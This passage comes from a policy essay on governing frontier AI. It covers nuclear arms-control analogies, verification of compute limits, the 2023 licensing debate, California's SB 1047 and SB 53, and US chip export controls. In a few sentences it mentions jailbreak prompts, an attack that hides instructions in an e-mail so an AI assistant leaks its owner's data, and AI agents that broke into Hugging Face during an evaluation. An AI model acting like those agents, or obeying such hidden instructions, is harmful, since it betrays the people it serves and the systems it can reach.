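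Belfield would reply that frontier chips are few, expensive and easy to find, so regulators could concentrate on five to ten very large companies and leave home computers alone. He expected a frontier training run in 2030 to need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and a data centre drawing five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. On this view, the data centre is the equivalent of the nuclear power station. If the rule covers only training, people who use chatbots need no more monitoring than people who use electricity.

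The reply works for a rule that applies only to frontier systems. Belfield wants his threshold to rise over time so that it covers only a few systems, and such a rule could leave nearly everyone alone. But it would also stop controlling each capability once the frontier moved past it. A government that wanted to prevent a particular capability permanently would have to keep its threshold fixed or lower it. At the threefold yearly fall in compute needs mentioned earlier, a $100 million training run would cost about $400,000 after five years, even without cheaper chips, so monitoring would have to extend to universities and small firms. The objection about liberty is therefore strong against permanent prevention but fairly weak against temporary monitoring of the largest runs.

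### Three objections to the nuclear model

The AI Frontiers essay objects that AI is too widely useful, has no input that suppliers can withhold, and gives its owners a gradual rather than a sudden advantage.

It notes that nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI has uses in every sector. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that civil nuclear work can be separated from military work. A country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade, and the United States has arrangements with nearly 50 countries on roughly those terms. Peaceful AI can't be separated from harmful AI in the same way, because a system that helps design medicines may also help design nerve agents.

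The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is blurrier than this suggests, because the centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for bombs. This was the main difficulty with Iran's nuclear program. Still, inspectors can measure enrichment, and they have no comparable way to measure an AI model's purpose. The objection is therefore strong against rules that depend on what a model is for. It is weaker against a limit on the size of training runs, although such a limit would also restrict many harmless uses, which nuclear controls mostly avoid doing.

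The claim about inputs goes too far. A company can refuse to sell a chip as easily as a state can refuse to sell uranium, and a large enough shortage will stop a frontier training run. The essay's stronger points are smuggling into China, Chinese manufacturers who may catch up, and algorithms that need fewer chips. Withholding chips only gains time, as the essay concedes, and the early nuclear monopoly also gained only time. CyberScoop recounts that President Truman and many of his aides expected the Soviet Union to need decades to build a bomb, but it tested one in 1949.

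The third objection contrasts a country's first bomb with its first AI model. Even one crude nuclear weapon changes how other states treat its owner, whereas an outdated AI model changes very little because its value depends on how good it is. This makes it hard to say where a treaty should draw the line. But a gradual advantage may also make an agreement easier to keep, since a rival would gain little from minor cheating. The essay allows that superintelligence could give its first owner a lasting lead. The stakes would then look more like those of nuclear weapons, but the leading country would have less reason to sign anything.

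Robert Trager, a political scientist, told CyberScoop in 2023 that he knew of no case in which major powers had agreed to limit a technology that they considered very important for their security and had no military substitute for. Governments might still agree to limit AI if they were persuaded that the technology would serve none of them. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, takes this approach, arguing that a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives, unlike nuclear weapons, which are tools that people control. If governments believed this, each would have a selfish reason not to build such a system. At present the United States and China both seem to expect large benefits from better AI.

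### Checking that nobody cheats

Even states that want an agreement need a way to check compliance. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept rather than a technical calculation.

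Daley applies this to a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China must declare every training run above a set size and let the other side monitor it. The agreement would only give warning, without capping either country's progress, so it requires less than most treaties do.

To check whether a training run stayed under the limit, a monitor might need to know how many chips a site has, how they connect, how busy they are, and something about the work itself. Inspectors must also look for undeclared sites, which becomes harder as training grows more efficient, because smaller sites begin to matter. If an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 20,000 of them need about five months for a run of 10²⁶ operations, and 2,000 need about four years. A regime could therefore tolerate 2,000 missing chips today. But if efficiency keeps tripling each year, in two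 years those 2,000 chips could reach the same capability in a little over five months.

An inspector who checks a declared AI training run could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory works. The same data centre may also serve commercial customers and intelligence agencies. Daley draws on research by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because access that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses to an enemy. Missile silos pose less of a problem because they stay in one place and can be counted by satellite.

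Better technology doesn't solve this by itself, because AI tools that help a monitor detect a forbidden run also help it infer secrets from harmless-looking records, including ones it stored years before. Daley expects a vicious circle in which the inspected state restricts access, which leaves doubts that opponents at home use to demand more intrusive checks. He therefore wants monitoring systems that separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state confirm what the monitor has collected. He admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a hostile state.

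Monitors would have to catch a forbidden training run while it is under way, because a trained model can be used and copied at once. Someone who diverts uranium still has to build a bomb, which gives other states time to respond. Frontier training runs take months, so catching one in time is possible in principle, but only if the evidence arrives continuously and the parties have already agreed how to respond. Monitors of training would still miss capabilities that come from extra compute when the model is run.

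Dodge and Hochberg call verification nearly impossible, in a part of their article that they say an AI model largely wrote. They expect China to sign a treaty and cheat, as Germany did after Versailles and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War, and they would rather deny China chips. But they cite smuggling and remote rental as proof that chips are hard to police, and both would also weaken unilateral denial. They also claim that nobody can inspect computing time or weights, which is fair only for weights.

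Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, are more hopeful about arms control in general, but they identify a gap in verification. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No instrument can identify a harmful AI system in this way, and methods for reading a model's inner workings are still too immature to convince experts on both sides. An agreement that forbids dangerous capabilities would need such an instrument, unlike one that limits compute.

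Baker (2023), in a study that Hatz reviews, thinks the difficulties could be reduced to a level that nuclear negotiators have handled, if agreements focus on chips and the technical work starts early. An early start matters because scientists spent two decades developing methods later used to verify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and there will probably be less time for AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, therefore want the United States to speed up verification research now, although they are not certain that slowing AI would be worth the drawbacks.

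### Chemical and biological weapons as models

Chemicals and microbes resemble AI more than uranium does in that ordinary industry depends on them. Governments have nonetheless built a strong inspection system for chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 193 member states and a system of checks with the force of international law (Sofi, 2026, *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*). Belfield cites its rigorous inspections as evidence that the nuclear regime is not the only precedent. The organisation already studies how AI might make chemical weapons easier to design. But it can't make an AI company hand over its test results, so despite its expertise, it depends on companies to share them voluntarily.

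Klyman and Piliero think the Biological Weapons Convention may be a more feasible model for AI, even though it has no inspection body. They would sort laboratories into tiers by risk and separate the power to authorise a laboratory from the power to shut it down. They want to restrain behaviour where states can't contain the technology. Their examples include the American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which requires warning of dangerous manoeuvres, and the 2015 pledge by China and the United States not to steal intellectual property by hacking. A similar agreement could require notice of large training runs or dangerous AI incidents.

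The Biological Weapons Convention is a less encouraging precedent than some proposals suggest. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. Belfield recalls that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections in the 1990s to protect its trade secrets, and the negotiations failed. Daley adds that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. A data centre is easier to find than a fermenter, but its owner has similar secrets to protect. The convention shows that governments can agree on a norm without agreeing on how to check compliance, and that a determined government can then ignore the norm for years.

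Other critics of the nuclear model prefer models unrelated to weapons. Afina and Lewis suggest a body like the US Food and Drug Administration for the release of AI products, along with an international scientific panel like the one on climate change. AI Frontiers also names the Food and Drug Administration, as well as the bodies that set standards for aviation and telecommunications. But a company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, so this alternative to the nuclear model is itself a form of licensing.

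## The licensing proposals of 2023 and California's SB 1047

The current dispute over licensing AI dates to 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. He suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain level of capability, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). He also proposed a new federal agency to license and audit models, according to Fortune (2025). Senators from both parties welcomed the idea of an agency. The law firm Pillsbury lists Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the idea's supporters.

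Senator Josh Hawley asked whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Altman hoped it would be like the printing press. The comparison was awkward for him because he was asking for AI licences, and governments had once licensed printers, largely to censor them. Christina Montgomery of IBM said at the same hearing that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI, not the technology itself, with the strictest rules where the stakes were highest.

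### The case for licensing in "Frontier AI Regulation"

Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out a much fuller proposal. Its 24 authors came from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, and not all of them endorsed every claim. The proposal concerned general-purpose models that could seriously threaten public safety, for example by helping an amateur make a biological weapon.

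Governments often regulate a technology where people use it, such as in hospitals or police forces. Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why this would not be enough for frontier models: unexpected capabilities, unsafe deployment and proliferation.

Developers cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do. Overall performance improves smoothly with more compute, but particular skills, such as arithmetic or answering questions in Persian, had sometimes seemed to appear suddenly, though researchers disputed this even then. Users also found new abilities after release, by telling a model to reason step by step or by connecting it to a search engine. A regulator who watches only a few sensitive industries may therefore miss a danger that no one, including the developer, has noticed.

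Developers may not be able to make a released model safe even when they know of a danger. In 2023 users regularly found prompts that got around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. An attacker could also hide instructions in an e-mail so that an AI assistant reading it would leak its owner's data.

Proliferation makes both problems harder to correct. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 adapting the model to imitate ChatGPT, although the result fell short of ChatGPT itself.

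Anderljung and colleagues proposed three measures. Experts, companies and civil society would develop safety standards. Developers would register and report their work to keep regulators informed. Governments would enforce the standards with fines or, if necessary, licences. A licence to release a model would resemble the approval of a new drug. A licence to develop one might also be necessary, because thieves could steal the weights before release and companies often use models internally first. They compared a development licence to the certificates for experimental aircraft and the registration of people who handle dangerous pathogens.

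"Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper, supported licensing only where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker rules seemed inadequate. It argued that licensing would probably be excessive for GPT-4 and its contemporaries, because no model in use appeared to have the severe capabilities it warned about. In 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The break-in was far less than a catastrophe, but it was much closer to the offensive cyber capability on the paper's list of dangerous capabilities.

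The paper also suggested in a footnote that a training run of 10²⁶ operations might distinguish the next generation of models. Biden's executive order and California's bill soon used the same number.

### Howard's objection

Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai reviewed the proposal as a critic and published the result the same month. The argument of Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, goes roughly like this:

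1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee that its owner will never use it for harm.
2. A regulator who insists on such a guarantee must keep the model itself from the public and allow them only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT.
3. People who have the full model can retrain it, study its weights and use it to build better models. They have far more power than people who have only the service.
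4. If AI becomes enormously powerful, ambitious companies and governments cannot accept having only the service. The rich ones will train their own models, and the unscrupulous will steal one.
5. The most powerful technology in history then belongs to those with a great deal of money or no scruples, and they may become stronger than any state.
6. So limiting who may possess the model creates the very imbalance of power that a safety policy should prevent.

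Howard concedes that licensing would do only modest damage if AI stopped improving. But its supporters propose it for the case where AI keeps improving, and he expects it to be disastrous in that case. He would instead regulate high-risk uses, require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure that infrastructure. He also wants open models, so that the many people who would defend society have the same tools as the few who would attack it.

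The third step seems right to me as a description of the incentives, but the sixth goes too far.

 

OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights private by choice, with no licensing law in force, so much of the imbalance exists without licensing. A licensing requirement would add a legal barrier for anyone who wants to reduce that imbalance by publishing a rival model. Publication would not make everyone equal either, since a company with 100,000 chips can do far more with the same weights than a person with one chip.

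Howard's alternative also depends on defenders gaining as much from open models as attackers do. This is plausible for software, where a company can send out a fix overnight. It is less plausible for a new pathogen, because a vaccine takes months to make and distribute even if AI designs it in an afternoon.

Some of his factual claims reflected the time in which he wrote. He thought limits on training compute were impossible to enforce, partly because volunteers could link their gaming computers over the internet, but frontier developers still train in huge data centres. He considered the best open models of July 2023 as good as the cheaper commercial ones. Open models have improved greatly since, though the best closed models still lead. He also cited an estimate that the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 was below 1%, which is hard to defend after the progress of the past three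 years.

Howard also claimed that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. That claim has held up less well, since the Hugging Face breach began in a developer's internal test. Howard could answer that a test is a use, but rules on uses such as medicine or policing would not have covered it.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on enforcement

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raised a more practical objection in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology. A criminal who wants a dangerous model will not apply for a licence, so the government would have to find unlicensed training runs. It could make data centres report customers who use a lot of compute, but this becomes less effective as the compute needed to train such a model falls, as described earlier.

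They pointed out that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, was trained on 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the lowest cloud price they quoted, that would cost roughly $800,000. Falcon was well behind GPT-4 even in 2023, and both are now out of date, but the calculation shows how quickly a capability can come within reach of small organisations.

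Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that licensing would gain a few years at most. This seems about right, since compute needs fall threefold each year, as mentioned earlier. The value of those years depends on how people use them. Someone who expects defences against AI-designed pathogens to be ready by then might accept licensing.

Meanwhile, they argued, licensing would leave a handful of companies in control and make several risks worse. If thousands of applications run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, someone it rejects once may be rejected everywhere. The few providers would also decide what chatbots may say and could influence opinion on a massive scale. Unlike Howard's argument, this one doesn't depend on AI becoming overwhelmingly powerful.

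Both halves of the argument can be true. Even if nobody could enforce a licence, it could reduce competition because law-abiding newcomers would obey it, while the criminals and foreign governments it was aimed at would ignore it.

### Would licensing favour large companies?

Narayanan and Kapoor described the lobbying for licences as regulatory capture. Howard noted that "Frontier AI Regulation" had many authors with connections to OpenAI and Google, and seven of the 24 did list OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft as an affiliation. Their employers' interests are a reason for suspicion, but a rule's effect on competition matters more than the motives of those who proposed it.

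Suppose compliance costs every developer $5 million a year. A large developer with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a small one with $20 million would spend 25%. If the small developer leaves the market, the large one may gain more from the reduced competition than it spends on compliance. Customers of both are worse off because they have fewer suppliers.

Supporters answer that a threshold can exempt small developers altogether. If the rule covers only models that cost over $100 million to train, complying costs the smallest company affected less than 5% of its training bill. Anderljung and colleagues also suggested subsidies for smaller organisations and a waiting period before former regulators may work for the companies they regulated.

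This answer deals well with the burden of paperwork but not with delay. A challenger has to cross the threshold to catch up with the leaders. If the compute needed to train an equally good model halves every eight months, and officials take eight months to approve the challenger's $100 million model, a rival could by then train one as good for about $50 million. The established company may have to wait too, but it can sell its older products in the meantime. So the time officials can take, and their freedom to refuse, probably matter more than the cost of compliance.

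One critic of AI regulation would accept a uniform cap on compute. From the New World's *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* argues that officials can apply a cap equally to everyone, whereas a licensing agency invites double standards that favour established companies.

### What SB 1047 required

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, called it a "commonsense measure" that would turn large AI companies' existing promises into law, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Under the bill, developers would assess their own models and could release them without a licence or anyone's permission, but the state's Attorney General could hold them accountable if they did so carelessly.

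California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models made by further training a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of over $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the compute thresholds every year, but the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation. The dollar thresholds permanently protected small developers, but they also meant that the law would not cover models with a dangerous capability once someone could train them for less than $100 million.

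SB 1047 required a developer, before training began, to protect the model against theft, publish a safety plan and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and any copies under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

The bill required developers to test before release whether a model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". It defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from certain crimes by an AI acting largely on its own; or other harms of similar gravity. Developers could not release a model if the risk was unreasonable. They also had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

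The penalty for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model with $100 million in training compute, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a repeat. A new Board of Frontier Models would approve the agency's regulations, and its nine members could not have a financial interest in the companies affected.

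SB 1047 would have required owners of large computing clusters to check any customer who rented enough compute to train a covered model. They would have had to record the customer's identity and means of payment, ask whether it intended to train such a model, and keep the records for seven years. They would also have had to be able to shut down the customer's work.

The bill defined a cluster as having a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100 chips at the numerical precision common in training, or about 25,000 in the chip's fastest mode. A customer could have trained a covered model on a cluster too small for the checks to apply, because 20,000 H100s can complete 10²⁶ operations in about five months.

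### The dispute and the veto

Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). OpenAI's opposition fits poorly with the simplest version of the capture theory, in which established companies welcome rules that burden their rivals. But a company might want a federal licence that certifies its models as safe and still oppose a state law that adds liability without such certification. By May 2025, Fortune reports, Altman was telling senators to keep doing what had worked before, so OpenAI's enthusiasm for regulation had cooled anyway.

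Open-weight developers had particular reason to worry because the bill would have required them to take reasonable care over copies of their models, including copies combined with other software, even though they could not control how other people used those copies. Howard had predicted this problem in 2023, when he argued that no open model could offer the same safety guarantees as a closed service.

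Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly to its thresholds. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, and so imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system. But he rejected the idea that California should wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that the state might have to act alone.

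Events since have only partly supported Newsom's warning about small models. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini, released the same month as his warning, supports it. But the Hugging Face breach involved an unreleased model from one of the largest developers, the kind of model SB 1047 would have had regulators examine. His preference for judging models by their use also has the weakness that Anderljung and colleagues had identified, since it does little about unexpected capabilities or stolen weights.

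### What returned in SB 53

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another Wiener bill, which took effect in January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter version of the same law. SB 53 kept most of SB 1047's disclosure requirements but dropped most of its requirements for developers to take action.

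| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes, with yearly updates |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General | To the Office of Emergency Services |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| CalCompute, a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No |
| Ability to carry out a full shutdown | Yes | No |
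| Customer checks by computing clusters | Yes | No |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No |
| Board of Frontier Models | Yes | No |
| Civil penalty | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Up to $1 million |

Large developers must also report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state (ZwillGen, 2025). The heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which largely resolves the objection about fixed costs. This threshold also makes the penalty rather small for the companies it covers, since the maximum fine of $1 million (BillTrack50) is at most 0.2% of their annual revenue.

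From the New World predicts that a state that insists on documenting an activity will eventually try to control it. California moved in the opposite direction, from control to documentation, between 2024 and 2025, but the federal MONITOR Act would now require the approval that Altman proposed in 2023.

SB 1047 might not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. Its ban on risky models exempted training and reasonable evaluation, and the breach began during an evaluation. The bill's requirements for security and a working shutdown would still have applied. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, but it requires large developers to publish and implement a framework that covers how they secure unreleased model weights.

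## American export controls on AI chips

Export controls on AI chips provide a real test of whether checks on compute work, because the United States has applied them to China since October 2022. California's SB 1047 provided no such test because it never took effect. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the export controls. Under an earlier name, the same bureau relaxed the encryption rules in 2000.

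### How the 2022 rules work

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted both advanced chips and the tools for making them:

1. An exporter needs a licence to send China a chip above a performance threshold, or a computer that contains one. Officials presume that they will refuse.
2. Goods bound for a Chinese supercomputer or advanced chip factory can need a licence even if they fall below the threshold. A supercomputer here means at least 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ high-precision operations a second) within 41,600 cubic feet.
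3. Stricter rules on foreign-made goods apply to 28 Chinese organisations that were already on the Entity List, the Bureau's blacklist. They include supercomputing centres and the facial-recognition company SenseTime.
4. Machines for making advanced chips need a licence. So does help from Americans in making such chips in China, even if the helpers can't tell what the chips are for.

TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips in Taiwan, so a ban on shipments from the United States would not have covered most of them. The rule therefore also covers foreign-made chips if their makers used certain American technology, software or equipment.

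The Bureau justified the controls by citing weapons design, military planning and surveillance of Chinese citizens. It added that China deliberately merges civilian and military research, which makes it hard to know where a chip will end up. Any regulator of general-purpose chips faces this problem, and the Bureau avoided it by denying China the chips whatever their use.

Under the original threshold, a chip needed a licence only if it both calculated fast enough and exchanged at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. Nvidia cut the connection speed to 400 gigabytes a second and legally sold the resulting chips, the A800 and H800, to China. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the test of connection speed, which brought both chips under control. In December 2024 it added controls on the fast memory that AI chips need. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues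 Concurrent Rules* describes the aim of those rules as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its own chip industry, which is broader than keeping chips from the army.

### Three tiers of countries

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licensing system to the whole world. The political scientist Henry Farrell described the rule in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, drawing partly on press reports of the draft.

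| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few close allies, such as Norway and Ireland | Almost free |
| 2 | Most of the world, including some traditional allies | National caps, with higher limits for companies that met American security and human-rights standards |
| 3 | China and some others | Very little |

A company from a Tier 1 country could get blanket permission to build data centres abroad if it kept at least three quarters of its compute in Tier 1 countries and put no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. The rule controlled the export of some model weights too. Its broader goal was to ensure that the United States and its allies always had more compute than everyone else.

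Farrell doubted that the Bureau could manage this. Officials who enforce financial sanctions can follow money through a few central clearing systems, but no such system records who ships chips to whom. The Bureau also lacked staff and good data, and it had expected about 1,600 extra licence applications a year from the 2022 chip rules alone.

His claim was never tested. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the Trump administration announced in May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau formally rescinded it in November 2026.

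### Selling the H200 to China

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the terms on 15 January 2026, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

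The Bureau now measures chips by "total processing performance", roughly the number of operations a second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000. The new policy covers chips below 21,000 with limited memory speed, if the exporter meets several conditions:

- No American customer may wait longer because of the sale, and the exporter may not divert factory capacity that would have served American customers. Total exports of a product to China may not exceed half of American sales, measured in computing power.
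- The buyer must screen its own customers and keep military users out, including those who would connect remotely. The exporter must list intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
- A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on model weights trained on them to users missing from the licence, unless the Bureau agrees.
- The exporter must describe the physical security of the site.
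- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, inside the United States, to confirm that the chips perform as the licence says.

The laboratory test is probably the most reliable of these safeguards because it doesn't depend on the honesty of anyone in China. But it only measures what the chip can do. To learn what happens to the chip afterwards, American officials rely largely on what the Chinese buyer tells the exporter, and they cannot inspect Chinese data centres to check.

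The customer checks did not exclude many large buyers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. Tencent was to get 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, and both are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. By the earlier calculation, 20,000 H100s can complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about five months, so 880,000 similar chips would be enough for 44 clusters of that size.

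However, none of the approved chips had shipped by May. China itself was reluctant to let them in. Reuters reported in January that Chinese customs officials had told agents the H200 was not permitted. Nvidia has since stopped selling them. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the Senate Banking Committee in December that Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If she meant the H200 licences, she confused approvals with sales.

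### Rented chips and the Megaspeed affair

Chinese companies also used American chips without importing them, by renting computing time from data centres in Southeast Asia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips in the early 2020s. The October 2023 rules barred exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not expressly mention renting. The Bureau had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export.

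One of these data-centre companies was Megaspeed of Singapore, a major Nvidia customer. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling. Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, and in late 2025 the case went to the Justice Department, according to New York Times reporting that Lau and colleagues summarise. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure.

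On 29 October 2026 the Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She also had a close relationship with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who acknowledged an affair, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board. That day the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies on the Entity List. The spying allegation remains unproven, and Beijing calls it baseless. The Attorney General said in November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026).

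Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, but he conceded that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, as IBTimes UK's *'I Think You Sold Out Your Country'* (2026) reports. Nvidia sells to computer manufacturers, which sell to cloud companies, so it often doesn't deal directly with the final user. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was unimpressed after hearing Nvidia's general counsel in private. He said the company probably had the controls of a video-game chip maker, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

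Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, exporters need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that they know gives Chinese companies, or companies from other arms-embargoed countries, more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A cluster of that size would take over ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, so the rule also covers rentals far smaller than frontier training requires. Data centres that already serve such customers above this level have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

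The legal basis for restricting remote access is doubtful. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau had supported a bill to give it this power, but Congress never passed it. The Bureau still says its 2023 rules already banned this kind of renting, so companies that relied on its advice may now have to defend themselves for doing so. Judge Fletcher objected to this kind of official discretion in the encryption case, but here officials are also reinterpreting rules retroactively.

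Three bills in Congress that would tighten chip controls further now have the approvals they need to go into the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. A few days before Eastland's article, Lau and colleagues described an updated version of the act as a permanent ban. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. The Match Act would tighten limits on chip-making tools, first through talks with allies and then by applying American rules to foreign companies. The defence bill still has to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

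### What the controls have changed

Some effects are easy to attribute to the controls. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to fit under the 2022 threshold. The controls also created the market for smuggled chips, and they probably account for much of the chip renting by Chinese companies in South-East Asia, because those companies would otherwise have bought more chips directly.

The scale of smuggling is much less certain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range is enough to fill anywhere from half of a 20,000-chip cluster to ten or more such clusters.

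Prosecutions have caught only part of this trade. On the day Trump announced the H200 sales, prosecutors in Texas announced a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips. If the H200s covered by the licences had shipped, legal sales would have been about six times the middle estimate for a year's smuggling.

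Chinese chip output has grown under the controls, partly because of subsidies for chip factories that Beijing began years before 2022. The Netherlands had also kept ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines out of China since 2019, so the 2022 rules aren't the only reason output hasn't grown faster. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If he was right, China's leading producer made at most modestly more chips than smugglers may have brought in the year before.

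The controls' effect on Chinese models is even harder to determine. Around the start of 2025, an American official told the Financial Times that Chinese models were six to 18 months behind American ones, as Farrell notes. Epoch AI later put the average gap since 2023 at about seven months. But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the controls, so the American lead predates them. American companies also had more money to spend.

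DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, surprised many people in December 2024 with a model close to the best American ones. DeepSeek said it had trained the model on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules. The model is therefore better evidence of a badly drawn threshold and efficient engineering than of what happens when a developer can't get good chips, though critics took it as proof that the controls had failed. The controls have probably left Chinese developers with less compute and higher expenses, but they clearly have not kept them far from the frontier.

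### Denial of supply and arms control

In the 2022 rule, the Bureau described the control as "unilateral". China did not agree to limit its own AI or accept inspectors, and the United States made no promises in return and accepted no limits on itself. Under an arms control agreement, each country could object if the other changed the terms, but the Bureau did not need China's consent when it changed the rule's terms in 2023, 2024, January 2026 and November 2026.

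This freedom is useful to Washington because it can deny China chips immediately, without having to trust China. But China still has an incentive to build substitutes even when Washington relaxes the rules, because a company that buys H200s this year may be unable to get parts or replacements next year. The December 2024 rules were meant to slow that effort by restricting memory and tools. If they fail, the United States will have less to offer China in a later agreement.

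### Security or trade policy?

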